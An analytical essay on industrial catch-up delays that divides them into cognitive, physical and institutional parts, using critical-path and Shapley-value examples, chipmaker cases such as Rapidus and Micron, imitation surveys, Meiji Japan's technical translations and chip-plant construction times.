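# Industrial Catch-up Delays: Their Cognitive, Physical and Institutional Parts

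## What a catch-up delay is and how it can be divided

An industrial catch-up delay is the time between a country's or firm's decision to make something that others already make and a stated point of success. It usually lasts years, even though the product has already been invented. During that time, engineers study the design, builders put up a plant, suppliers make the machines for it, and the plant produces a good deal of scrap before it produces usable goods. Meanwhile, somebody has to find the money and get the permits. Knowing how much of the delay each activity accounts for helps in estimating how fast the next latecomer could go, but these shares depend more than one might expect on the method used to divide the delay.

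The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus is an example of a catch-up delay that has not yet ended. Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in 2022, and it has since received $15 billion from the Japanese government without starting commercial production, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026), a Chinese version of a Reuters story. Rapidus wants to make "2-nanometre" chips, a label that refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and not to any real dimension on the chip, as Heise explained in *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*.

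### Where the clock starts and stops

According to the trade magazine AEI, Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and finished its clean room, the dust-free hall where chips are made, in 2024. In December 2024 it received a machine that prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and on 1 April 2025 it made a first successful exposure. By July 2025 it had prototype transistors. Rapidus plans to start producing standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028, but has delayed its high-performance chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*.

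The length of a catch-up delay in chipmaking depends on where you start and stop counting. Rapidus took 22 months from breaking ground to producing a prototype. From its founding to its first standard chips, it will need about five years if the plan holds. The AI chips that most customers want in volume will take longer than that, though how much longer is unknown. If the end point is competitive quality, that point shifts as competitors improve. Nobody was mass-producing 2-nanometre chips when Rapidus began, but by summer 2026 the Taiwanese leader TSMC was making them steadily for Apple. Rapidus is so far a censored case, meaning an abandoned or unfinished project for which we know only that success takes longer than the time observed. Leaving out such projects and averaging only the successes is survivorship bias, which tends to make catching up look quicker than it is.

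The start of a delay is just as hard to define. One can count from the first study, the political decision or the day the money arrives. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, is no latecomer, but its planned plant in New York State shows how much the choice matters. Micron announced the project in 2022 and later postponed the opening of the first plant to 2030, as Hornbeck (2025) reported in *Construction delayed for $100bn semiconductor fabrication plant in New York*. It scheduled the ground-breaking for January 2026, after a final round of environmental review and permits, according to Williams in *Micron New York megafab to break ground on 16 January*. The plant would therefore open eight years after the announcement and about four after the ground-breaking. Yet in July 2026 the company said it was more than a quarter ahead of its original plan, according to W.Media in *Micron begins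 vertical construction at Clay fab ahead of schedule* (2026).

These choices change both the total delay and each part's share of it. If the clock starts when the money arrives, it leaves out the search for money, so finance will look unimportant however long it took. If the clock stops at the first working unit, it leaves out most of the learning on the factory floor. Vague end points also make forecasts hard to compare. As the historian Gordin shows in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Americans after 1945 kept predicting a Soviet atomic bomb in "five years", which could mean five years to a reactor, a test or a stockpile.

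### Three parts and a mixed stage

The cognitive part of a catch-up delay is the time people spend figuring out how a design or process works and how to reproduce it. At a chip plant, that includes the weeks engineers spend finding out why a batch of memory cells failed.

The physical part is the time spent building plants, making and installing equipment, obtaining materials and waiting for production runs to finish. These steps are necessary even for a company that fully understands the technology. A large chip plant can hold 2,000 machines, each with about 50 pipe and cable connections, and takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build, according to Semiconductor Digest.

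The institutional part is the time lost to finance, management, permits, political decisions, embargoes and changes of goal. Micron's New York project is a fairly clear example, because its ground-breaking was delayed until 2026 even though the company already knew how to make memory chips.

The ramp is the period between a plant's first output and the point when it reaches its planned output and quality. Progress is measured by yield, the share of units produced that work, and by how close the plant is to its design capacity, the output it was built to reach. For example, a plant with a design capacity of 1,000 chips a day that runs at half that rate with a 40 percent yield makes 200 good chips a day. Raising that number takes thought, such as working out which step is ruining the chips, as well as more machines, material and runs, so the ramp involves both the cognitive and physical parts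 of the delay.

Published figures for construction time often include the ramp-up of operations. *Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance*, a study of memory-chip plants around the world, counts both building a plant and ramping up its operations as "time-to-build". This time was shorter when the firm or the industry had more experience, and longer for projects that pushed the technological frontier. These results are what one would expect if a good part of the "building" time is spent learning, but the size of that part cannot be worked out from the combined total.

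The knowledge a latecomer needs also comes in two forms. Codified knowledge is written down in drawings, manuals, patents or software. For example, a chip plant gives its customers a process design kit, which contains the information they need to design circuits that the plant can make. Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have not written down and usually pass on by working alongside others. A technician who can tell from a slight drift in the readings that a machine needs cleaning may never have put the rule into words.

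Rapidus may lack tacit knowledge. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, reported that the company had shown working transistors but was finding it much harder to combine them into working cells of SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself. Rapidus may be following a transistor design from its research partner IBM, which, as Heise pointed out, no longer runs any chip plants. Such a partner can share a design and much laboratory experience, but less knowledge of how to run a factory day to day. A flaw in the process or an unsuitable machine could also explain the memory trouble.

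The division matters for artificial intelligence because greater intelligence would shorten some parts of the delay more than others. An AI that understands designs and processes much faster than people do would remove most of a typical catch-up delay if that delay was mostly cognitive, but faster understanding alone would remove little if it was mostly construction, machine-making and politics.

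### Three ways to assign shares

Take an invented plant. Its founders need three years to raise the finance, and its engineers need two years to study the design. Both efforts start on the same day. Construction can begin only when both are complete, and it takes three years. The ramp takes another two. The plant reaches full output after eight years:

total = max(3, 2) + 3 + 2 = 8.

We can divide a catch-up delay among the project's stages by the effort each stage took, by its place on the critical path, or by how much sooner the project would have finished without that stage.

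Effort is the easiest way to measure the parts of a delay, and the least helpful. In years of activity, the four stages add up to ten, although the project lasted eight, and the design study accounts for a fifth of the total. In hours of labour, its share is smaller. Five hundred engineers working for two years put in about two million hours, while building a large chip plant takes 30 to 40 million, so the design study is about a twentieth of the two combined. Measuring by money would give a different share again. These figures are useful for a budget, but they don't show how long the work takes, since a thousand people working for one day put in as much effort as one person working for a thousand days.

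The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets a project's total length. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, worked out the method for the chemical company du Pont with help from the computer maker Remington Rand. The planner draws each job as an arrow between two events and then computes the earliest time at which each event can happen:

earliest time of event j = the largest value, over all jobs leading into j, of (earliest time of the job's starting event + the job's duration).

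A second pass works backwards from the finish to find the latest time each event can happen without delaying the project. If the time available for a job equals its duration, the job is critical, and any delay to it delays the project. A job with time to spare has float. Kelley and Walker also treated the wait for a delivery as a separate job and counted the authorization of funds as a delivery, so funding appears on the same diagram as physical work.

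In the invented plant, finance, construction and the ramp are critical, and their shares of the delay are three, three and two years. The design study has a year of float, so its share is zero. The shares add up to eight years, but a small change in one task's duration can make a different task critical and change the shares sharply. If the founders had found their money in 23 months, the design study would have been critical with a share of two years, and finance's share would have been zero. Records of industrial projects are seldom good enough to settle a difference of a month. Kelley and Walker looked for a way to measure how critical a job is when its duration is uncertain, but left the problem open, calling the difficulties "partly philosophical and partly mathematical".

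English construction lawyers argue over the same puzzle. The Society of Construction Law's *SCL Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017) gives an example in which a builder's own fault will push completion from 21 January to 25 February. A few weeks after the fault, the client orders a change that would by itself have delayed the work from 1 to 14 February. On one view, both parties caused the delay in those two weeks, since either event would have been enough. On the other, the client's change caused no delay, because the work was already going to be late. The Society recommends the second view, which lower courts had also recently taken. The question is still open, though. The law firm CMS notes in *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in England* that the Court of Appeal has since favoured a definition of concurrent delay that differs from the Protocol's and depends on whether the causes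 have roughly equal force.

Asking how much sooner the project would have finished without a given part shows the difficulty. Without the design study, the invented plant would have finished no sooner, because construction would still have waited three years for money. Without the wait for finance, it would have finished one year sooner, because construction would still have waited two years for the design. Without either, it would have finished three years sooner. The separate savings add up to only one year because, for the other two years, finance and the design study were both unfinished, and either alone would have held up construction.

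*Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa, 2024) applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors so that the shares add up to the total. Applying it here means removing the stages one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the time saved by removing each stage. Removing finance first saves one year, and then removing the design study saves two. Removing the design study first saves nothing, and then removing finance saves three. The averages are two years for finance and one for the design study.

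| Stage | Years of activity | Years on the critical path | Years saved by removing it alone | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Design study | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Construction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ramp | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The Shapley column divides the delay fairly in one sense, but it does not predict how much time an improvement would save. Speeding up the design study alone will not save the one year that the rule assigns to it. To find what a particular improvement would save, one has to return to the removal test and state what else changes at the same time.

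The removal test also needs a baseline, because how much a stage contributed to a delay depends on what one would otherwise have expected of it. In a small example from Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues, two jobs run side by side, each takes seven units of time instead of the expected five, and the project ends one unit late. Both jobs overran by the same amount, but the rule also takes into account the range of times each could have taken, which was zero to ten units for the first and two to eight for the second. It assigns 0.32 of the delay to the first job and 0.68 to the second.

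This matters in practice for a latecomer, since an experienced firm would also have to build a plant. According to Semiconductor Digest, one very large chip plant in Taiwan took about 20 months to build, while plants in the United States take 38. The American figure runs from permitting and design to the first wafers, so slower building probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The invented plant's three years of construction include 16 months of avoidable delay if the baseline is Taiwanese, but none if it is American.

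### What a faster stage is worth

Most improvements shorten a stage without abolishing it. If the stages follow one another, the rule is simple:

new total = T₁/s₁ + T₂/s₂ + … + Tₙ/sₙ,

where T is the time a stage used to take and s is the factor by which it has become faster. Computer scientists know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If half of a sequential project is cognitive, then even infinitely fast thinking only halves the total, and a tenfold gain would require the cognitive part to fill at least nine-tenths of the time.

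When stages run in parallel, speeding one up shortens the total only as far as it shortens the critical path. Suppose the invented plant's ramp is half thinking and half waiting for equipment and production runs, one after the other. If all thinking becomes ten times faster, the design study falls from two years to about ten weeks, but this saves no time because finance, which runs alongside it, still takes three years. The thinking half of the ramp falls from a year to about five weeks, so the new total is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1 years, a saving of 0.9 years.

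Suppose instead that the founders can raise the money in one year. At the original speed of thinking, the plant takes seven years, because the design study now takes longer than the fundraising. With thinking ten times faster, it takes 1 + 3 + 1 + 0.1 = 5.1 years. The same improvement in thinking now saves 1.9 years, more than twice as much as before, although only the fundraising time has changed. A single percentage for "the cognitive share" can therefore mislead even when every date used to calculate it is right.

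Kelley and Walker gave every job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a "crash" duration, the shortest possible. Between the two, shortening the job raises its cost. Economists can express this trade-off as a time-cost elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a project's duration falls by one percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, finishing 10 percent sooner costs roughly 5 percent more.

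### Hard cases

Some periods are hard to sort this way, most importantly those in which people learn by producing. A critical-path diagram assumes that each job is complete before the next begins, but during a production ramp engineers repeatedly change a setting, run a batch and measure the result. In December 2026, Nikkei's reporters found Rapidus at this stage, with memory cells improving too slowly and no settled technique for stable mass production, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), a Chinese account of their story. They expected yield to need more time even after production starts.

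Suppose the two-year ramp of the invented plant consists of 13 rounds, each with six weeks of waiting for a batch and two weeks of working out what to try next. By elapsed time, the cognitive part is 26 weeks and the physical part is 78. Instant analysis would save the 26 weeks, but better engineers would also choose better experiments. If they needed only five rounds and no time for analysis, the ramp would take 30 weeks instead of 104. Waiting for a batch is physical time by definition, but the number of batches depends on how well people think, so the time spent on analysis understates how much time greater intelligence could save. The ramp would still take at least six weeks, because somebody has to run at least one batch.

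Rapidus's postponement of its AI chips is hard to divide for another reason. The company says customers raised their demands, so the design kit is more complex and needs a good deal of rework. That sounds like a change of goal, which is institutional, but the rework itself is engineering thought. The trouble with memory cells also suggests that the company might have been late even with the old specifications. The months of delay may well have two sufficient causes, like the years when the invented plant had neither money nor a design.

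A shortage of engineers caused by policy presents the opposite problem. Suppose a government bars foreign specialists from a new plant, and local recruits need two extra years to acquire the skills the foreigners would have brought. The plant lacks knowledge, much of it tacit. Either lifting the ban or finding another source of the same skills would have saved the two years, so testing each remedy separately and adding the savings gives four years for a two-year delay. By definition, the two years belong to the institutional part, because a political decision caused them. An estimate of what a very capable AI could save should still count them as recoverable, provided that the government would allow the plant to use the AI.

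## Time spent understanding the design

Before a latecomer can order machines or lay out a factory, its engineers have to find out what they are going to make. For a water pump, they must learn how much water it lifts, how high, and how long it runs before something wears out. They must also learn how the housing, shaft and seals fit together, which materials the parts need, and the tolerances, or how far each part may stray from its stated size. Finally, they must learn the manufacturing process, including how to cast the housing without cavities and how hard to make the shaft.

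A sample pump is most useful for learning what the product does and how it fits together. The engineers can run it, take it apart and measure it, and a laboratory can identify the alloys. Tolerances are harder to determine. If the shaft measures 19.98 millimetres, nobody can tell from that one shaft whether the original maker would have accepted 19.90. The sample also gives little idea of how many shafts the maker scrapped, or what it changed to scrap fewer.

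A drawing normally states dimensions, tolerances and materials, but it may leave out most of the process. A patent explains the principle of an invention, often without the settings that make production cheap. A licence itself only gives permission, although licensors often supply drawings, manuals and training with it.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 respondents at American firms, from 130 lines of business, to rate ways of learning about a rival's new technology on a scale from one to seven. Taking a product apart scored 4.8 for learning about products but only 4.1 for processes. Licences scored 4.6 for both, and patent documents about 4. The firm's own research and development scored highest, with 5.0 for products and 4.8 for processes, so even an imitator apparently learns a good deal by doing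 the work again. The scale has no fixed anchor, and a gap of a tenth or two means little.

The same respondents thought that secrecy protects processes better than products. A firm has to release its product to customers, but it can keep outsiders from seeing how the product is made.

How much a sample reveals also depends on the industry. Levin and colleagues found that guided missiles and some kinds of industrial machinery were expensive to copy even though patents gave little protection, presumably because the products are so complex. By contrast, the economist Edwin Mansfield wrote in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that an imitator could often work out an unpatented drug's composition and start making it quickly and cheaply. Some electronics makers seal their circuits in epoxy resin to make copying harder.

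Patents can even speed up imitation. For two of the unpatented products Mansfield studied, a patent would have reduced the time and money needed to copy them, because the innovator would have had to disclose something it had kept secret.

### How long copying takes

Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first direct measurements of imitation in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Imitators already existed for 34 of the products, and the innovating firm estimated what an imitator would need for each of the other 14.

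Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's applied research, if it did any, to the date its version went on sale. This period included product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, investment in plant and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long.

Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator had taken. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield attributed many of these cases to know-how that the innovator had gained from long experience with related products and that did not appear in patents. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, traced much of the variation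 in cost to the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, whether the product was a drug under federal regulation, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented.

It would be a mistake to read the 70 percent as the cognitive part of the delay, since it includes building and equipping a plant. It does tell us something about the cognitive part, though, if we assume that the imitator does the physical work no faster than the innovator did. All the time it saves is then thinking time. If thinking filled a share x of the innovator's time, it fills this share of the imitator's:

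imitator's thinking share = (x − 0.30) / 0.70.

If half of the innovator's time went on thinking, for example, the imitator's share would be 29 percent.

The 1981 study does not report x. The closest substitute is a cost breakdown in Mansfield (1988), *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, which compared 50 pairs of American and Japanese firms of similar size in the same industries. The American firms spent 18 percent of the cost of a new product on applied research, 8 percent on specifications and 17 percent on a prototype or pilot plant, a total of 43 percent. If time were divided in the same proportions as cost, x would be 0.43 and the imitator's thinking share would be 19 percent.

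Time probably isn't closely proportional to cost. A small research team can work for years on salaries that would buy only a few machines, so x may well be higher. If x were 0.60, the imitator's share would be 43 percent. But building a prototype is partly physical work, which lowers the estimate. A range from about a fifth to two-fifths seems reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about building times that nobody has checked product by product.

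To turn these shares into months, we need to know how long copying takes. Levin and colleagues asked how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation and have a significant effect on the market. The table sorts 129 lines of business by their median answer for new products.

| New product | Under 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | Over 5 years | Timely copying not possible |
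|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 18 | 67 | 39 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Typical, patented | 5 | 39 | 72 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Major, unpatented | 3 | 22 | 89 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Major, patented | 2 | 6 | 64 | 40 | 8 | 9 |

Most firms could therefore copy an ordinary unpatented product within a year, while a major one usually took one to three years. Processes generally took a little longer to copy. In 55 lines of business, copying a typical unpatented process took more than a year or was not possible in time, compared with 44 for products.

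Harabi (1991), in *Innovation versus Imitation*, found similar figures in a Swiss survey of 358 firms. The median copying time was about 10 months for a typical unpatented innovation, 16 months for a major unpatented one, 18 months for a typical patented one and two years for a major patented one. Respondents also thought that only about three firms in a market could duplicate a major innovation. These times are for strong rivals, and a newcomer to the industry would probably take longer.

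### Why outside knowledge saves some firms more time than others

Firms differ in how much time they save by having access to somebody else's technology. Mansfield's 1988 article began with a survey of 75 American and 50 Japanese firms in six industries. The Japanese firms thought that American firms took 18 percent longer to develop and introduce a new product or process than Japanese firms did, and spent 23 percent more. The American firms estimated these differences at 6 and 10 percent.

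The two sides agreed that Japan was well ahead in machinery, where Americans took 17 percent longer by their own estimate and 23 percent longer by the Japanese one. In instruments, the Japanese estimated a 38 percent gap in time, while the Americans estimated none. There was little difference in chemicals. The estimates disagree enough that they are better treated as informed opinions than as measurements.

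Mansfield then compared how much time and money 30 matched pairs of American and Japanese firms had spent on new products between 1975 and 1985, separating products based on a firm's own technology from those based on outside technology. He found no significant difference between the countries when firms used their own technology, but Japanese firms were clearly faster and spent less when they used outside technology. They needed about 25 percent less time and 50 percent less money for these products than for products based on their own technology, while American firms needed almost as much time and money with outside technology as with their own.

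*The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, a longer paper by Mansfield with data from about 200 firms, reached the same conclusion about outside technology.

The American firms did save time in development, when they worked out the product, but they lost it in commercialization, between developing the product and selling it. Commercialization took American firms longer with outside technology than with their own, while it took Japanese firms about 10 percent less time with outside technology. According to Mansfield, the Japanese firms were more likely to make technical changes to the copied product and cut its production costs, while the Americans spent more on positioning it in the market. In the separate cost breakdown, tooling, equipment and facilities made up 44 percent of the cost of a new product in Japan and 23 percent in the United States.

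This comparison is relevant to catching up because many of the products based on outside technology were imitations in important respects. The Japanese time saving of 25 percent is close to the 30 percent that imitators in the 1981 study saved on average. The American result suggests that a firm can understand a design sooner without reaching the market earlier.

Transferring know-how costs money even when its owner is willing to help. In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, Teece (1977) measured this cost as the value of the resources needed to move a manufacturing technology successfully from plants in one country to plants in another. Later writers usually quote an average of 19 percent of total project cost across his 26 projects, with a range from 2 to 59 percent. These figures are shares of cost rather than time, and firms can spend more to finish sooner, a tradeoff Teece also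 studied in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977).

### Written knowledge in Meiji Japan

The firms in these surveys could at least read the technical literature of their trade, which most of the world could not do in 1870. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. They included applied science, industry, technology, commerce and agriculture, but not medicine or pure science. Of the books they counted, 84 percent were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had access to 71.

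Japan started in much the same position. Its language had no words for many of the new machines, and translators needed to agree on new ones. Government translators built terms out of Chinese characters. "Telegraph", for example, became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". The government's translation institute published an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. Japanese gained about 100 new words a year before the second dictionary and more than 1,000 after it.

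Government employees made up 74 percent of the people known to have translated technical works between 1870 and 1885. The National Diet Library holds 706 technical books published in Japanese by 1880 and 2,823 published by 1890. In 1870, no European language except English and French had as many as 2,823.

To find out whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had the most to learn. They collected 460 English-language technical books, most of them from the middle of the nineteenth century, and compared their wording with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The comparison gives each industry a score:

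relevance = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|),

where P and M are lists of weighted counts of the words and two-word phrases in the patents and in the industry's manuals. The score is zero if the two have no vocabulary in common and one if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn came out highest, at 0.146, while lead, spices and charcoal scored about 0.01 or less. Since the score uses no Japanese texts, it can't be distorted by what the Japanese chose to translate.

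They then compared the scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. In Japanese industries whose scores were one standard deviation higher, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. If two industries start with equal exports, and one's exports grow at 17 percent a year and the other's at 5 percent, the first will export about 15 times as much as the second after 25 years. The productivity difference adds up to about a third over the same period.

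The scores account for only about 11 percent of the variation in export growth across the 71 Japanese industries in the main comparison.

Two further results, one across regions and one on timing in Japan, support the idea that written knowledge made the difference. Regions that spoke one of the four languages with large technical literatures showed a similar but smaller pattern, while poor regions without such a literature did not. In Japan, the industries with the most to learn from British technology grew more slowly than the others between 1875 and 1880. This reversed around 1890, and by 1895 those industries were clearly growing faster, long after Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and begun its political reforms in 1868.

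Trained engineers might be a rival explanation, since they could have helped the same industries at the same time. The government hired 2,400 foreigners as instructors or advisers, and its Imperial College of Engineering, founded in 1871, taught in English from British manuals. The college's early graduates would have been reaching positions of responsibility at about the time the relationship reversed, and textile mills needed them more than charcoal burners did. Mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive in the 1890s. These engineers also depended on written knowledge, but they could read it without a Japanese translation, and they learned in person from people who had practised the trade. Growing industries may also have created some of the demand for technical books.

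The study therefore makes a good case that a latecomer in this period needed access to written technical knowledge, whether in translation or through people who could read the originals. Juhász and colleagues call such access necessary but not sufficient, and point to China, which went from about 1,000 technical books in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s. Yet Chinese income per head in 1961 was barely above its 1950 level, and growth did not pick up until after 1976, a delay they blame on Mao's policies.

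The study also does not measure how many years the books saved, because it compares growth rates rather than project times. Its closest evidence is the story of Japan's first modern cotton mill, at Kagoshima. The lord of the domain showed his technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, an English book on cotton spinning. Ishikawa could not read English, so he had it translated into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired Ishikawa.

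Juhász and colleagues seem to go too far in attributing the eleven years to this roundabout way of learning. A Japanese edition would have saved the year of translation, and perhaps some time puzzling over unfamiliar machinery, but nothing in the story explains the other ten years. The lord decided to build the mill only after he became interested in the book, so some of those years came before there was any project to delay.

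Translating technical literature for a whole country is a separate task from understanding one product. Japan took more than 20 years to get from its first English dictionary to a technical literature comparable in size to those of Western countries. Every industry could then use these dictionaries and books, so including the 20 years in each new mill's delay would count the same work many times.

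### How much of the delay is thinking

For a firm already in the trade, the surveys give a rough estimate of the cognitive part of the delay before production starts. Harabi's median copying times run from ten months for a typical unpatented innovation to two years for a major patented one. If thinking takes 19 to 43 percent of that time, it would take two to four months for the typical innovation and five to ten months for the major one. At the same shares, five years of copying would include about one to two years of thinking.

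The estimated time should be longer for latecomers who get little benefit from the innovator's work. If a product takes an ordinary imitator two years, the average ratio of 0.70 implies that the innovator needed about 34 months. A latecomer that had to repeat all of the innovator's thinking would spend 43 to 60 percent of that time on it, or roughly 15 to 20 months. A firm without trained engineers could take longer, but none of these surveys covers such firms.

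The evidence suggests that understanding the design takes between a couple of months and about two years for most products, or between a fifth and three-fifths of the time to first sale. Nobody has timed this step separately, so a sceptic could reasonably accept only that it takes no longer than the whole copying process.

Industries differ a good deal within this range. Levin and colleagues found statistically significant differences between industries in copying time for nearly every type of innovation, but not in copying cost. Drugs probably belong near the bottom, at least where an imitator can identify the compound and no patent protects it. In the 1981 study, patents raised the cost of imitating a drug by a median of about 30 percent, compared with 10 percent in chemicals and 7 percent in electronics and machinery. Missiles and complex machinery belong near the top, because an imitator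 who takes them apart still has much to work out.

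## Time spent building plants and equipment

Once a latecomer's engineers know what to make and how, the firm needs a plant and equipment. A pump maker might rent a workshop and buy second-hand lathes within a few months. A chip plant takes about two years from the start of construction to the first chips, even for a company that has built several before.

### From bare ground to the first product

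The owner first has to find a site. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy paper on the American chip industry, reports that a chip plant can occupy hundreds of acres. The site has to be well away from highways, railways and runways, because vibration disrupts the machines, but within reach of an international airport, because most of the chip trade goes by air.

Contractors then level the ground and pour the foundations. A very large plant takes about 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel, according to Semiconductor Digest. Meanwhile, the local utilities bring in water and power. By VerWey's figures, a modern chip plant uses around five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. A new power line delays the plant only if it takes longer to finish than the building.

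Builders fit out the clean room inside the finished shell and lay pipes for gases, chemicals and water before the machines arrive. One extreme ultraviolet machine from the Dutch manufacturer ASML fills 40 freight containers, which travel on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Fitters set each machine in place, connect it and test it on its own before engineers try the whole sequence. At Rapidus, at least three months passed between the delivery of such a machine and its first successful exposure.

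Finally, engineers send a few wafers through every step to check that the machines work together. The industry calls this run "first silicon". OECD's *The chip landscape* counts a plant as in production from this point, although the plant may still be far from full output.

### How long construction takes

The table below gives construction times for several kinds of plant. The figures for chip plants come from VerWey, who averaged 635 projects on new sites between 1990 and 2020. Those for car and robot factories come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI. The builder Exyte supplied the times for two plants that make blank silicon wafers for Siltronic.

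| Plant | Period measured | Months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants, Japan | Start of construction to production | 19 | VerWey |
| Chip plants, South Korea | Same | 20 | VerWey |
| Chip plants, Taiwan | Same | 21 | VerWey |
| Chip plants, Europe and Middle East | Same | 23 | VerWey |
| Chip plants, China | Same | 23 | VerWey |
| Chip plants, Americas | Same | 24 | VerWey |
| Chip plants, Southeast Asia | Same | 26 | VerWey |
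| Two Siltronic wafer plants | Start of project to "ready for equipment" | 18 and 22 | Exyte |
| Tesla's car plant in Shanghai | Ground-breaking to trial production | 8 | Denain and Rivière |
| Car or robot factory, China | Building a new factory | Usually 10–12, at best 6–9 | Denain and Rivière |
| Car or robot factory, most Western countries | Same | 24 or more | Denain and Rivière |
| Existing car plant, United States | Conversion to a new product | 6–10 | Denain and Rivière |

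The regional averages for chip plants are close together, but construction times have moved in opposite directions in the United States and China. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s, while the number of new plants fell from 55 to 22. In China, the average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 days in the 2010s, while the number of new plants rose from 75 to 95.

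VerWey blames American permitting rules for part of the slowdown. They may well deserve some blame, but he measures from the start of construction, so his figures exclude time spent on permits obtained before then. Larger and more complicated plants could also explain it, but Taiwan's average construction time rose by only about a month between the 1990s and the 2010s, while its firms took the lead in the most advanced chips. Lack of practice seems at least as likely, since American contractors had far fewer chip plants to learn on.

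According to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, Exyte's estimates instead separate the months before construction from construction itself.

| Location | Permits and design (months) | Construction (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |

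An American plant takes 19 months longer to complete than a Taiwanese one, and 11 of those months come after construction begins. Tom's Hardware mentions that American builders do not work around the clock. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz told Semiconductor Digest that experience was one of the main reasons for the gap. He said Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half the detail in Western ones because the builders do the same work every day and don't need it.

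That is tacit knowledge held by the builders, not by the engineers who design the chips. The extra months count as physical time by definition, but better construction knowledge would save some of them. The owner's experience probably matters less. VerWey found that China built very large chip plants faster than any other region, and foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC ran most of its advanced ones.

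Car factories take less time to build, at least in China, because they need no clean room and their machines tolerate more vibration and dust. The American figures of six to ten months to convert an existing car plant and at least 24 to build a new one suggest that the site and the building take roughly 14 to 18 months. The true figure may be lower, because a converted plant also keeps some of its old equipment.

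Creating an entire industry takes longer than building one factory. Denain and Rivière point out that the United States needed four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing during the Second World War, even with government money and wartime urgency.

### Waiting for machines

The time from ground-breaking to production includes both constructing the building and installing the machines, and official statistics rarely separate the two. The OECD's database lists a plant as under construction whether contractors are putting up the walls or fitters are installing equipment.

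Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* ends the Taiwanese construction period at "handover", presumably when the builder gives the plant to its owner. Construction to that point takes 13 months, while VerWey's Taiwanese plants of the 2010s took 21 months to reach production, so the time from handover to production is roughly eight months. The same subtraction for the United States gives six months.

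Installing and testing the machines might therefore take six to eight months after the building is ready. This estimate is weak because the two samples cover different plants. Semiconductor Digest also describes the American period as ending when wafer production can start. If that is right, the American subtraction does not measure the time spent on machines.

Whether a plant loses time waiting for a machine depends on when the owner orders it. Installation can begin when both the machine and the building are ready:

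start of installation = max(B, O + L),

where B is the month in which the building is ready, O is the month of the order and L is the lead time, or the number of months from order to delivery. Suppose the building will be ready in month 20 and the machine has a lead time of 18 months. If the owner orders it at ground-breaking, it arrives two months early and causes no delay. If the owner orders it in month 10, it arrives in month 28, and the hall stands empty for eight months. If a boom then stretches the lead time to 30 months, even an order at ground-breaking leaves the hall empty for ten.

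A latecomer has two good reasons to order equipment late. It can't choose its machines until it has settled on a process, so time spent working out the process can be recorded as a wait for equipment. The order also commits most of the money for the plant. Exyte puts equipment at over 80 percent of a chip plant's capital cost, while VerWey puts the building at 20 to 40 percent, which implies a somewhat lower share for equipment.

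Lead time includes both making the machine and waiting behind other customers' orders. A firm that pays extra may get its machine sooner, but another customer then waits longer. If every firm wants to build at once, the machine makers have to expand, which means building plants of their own.

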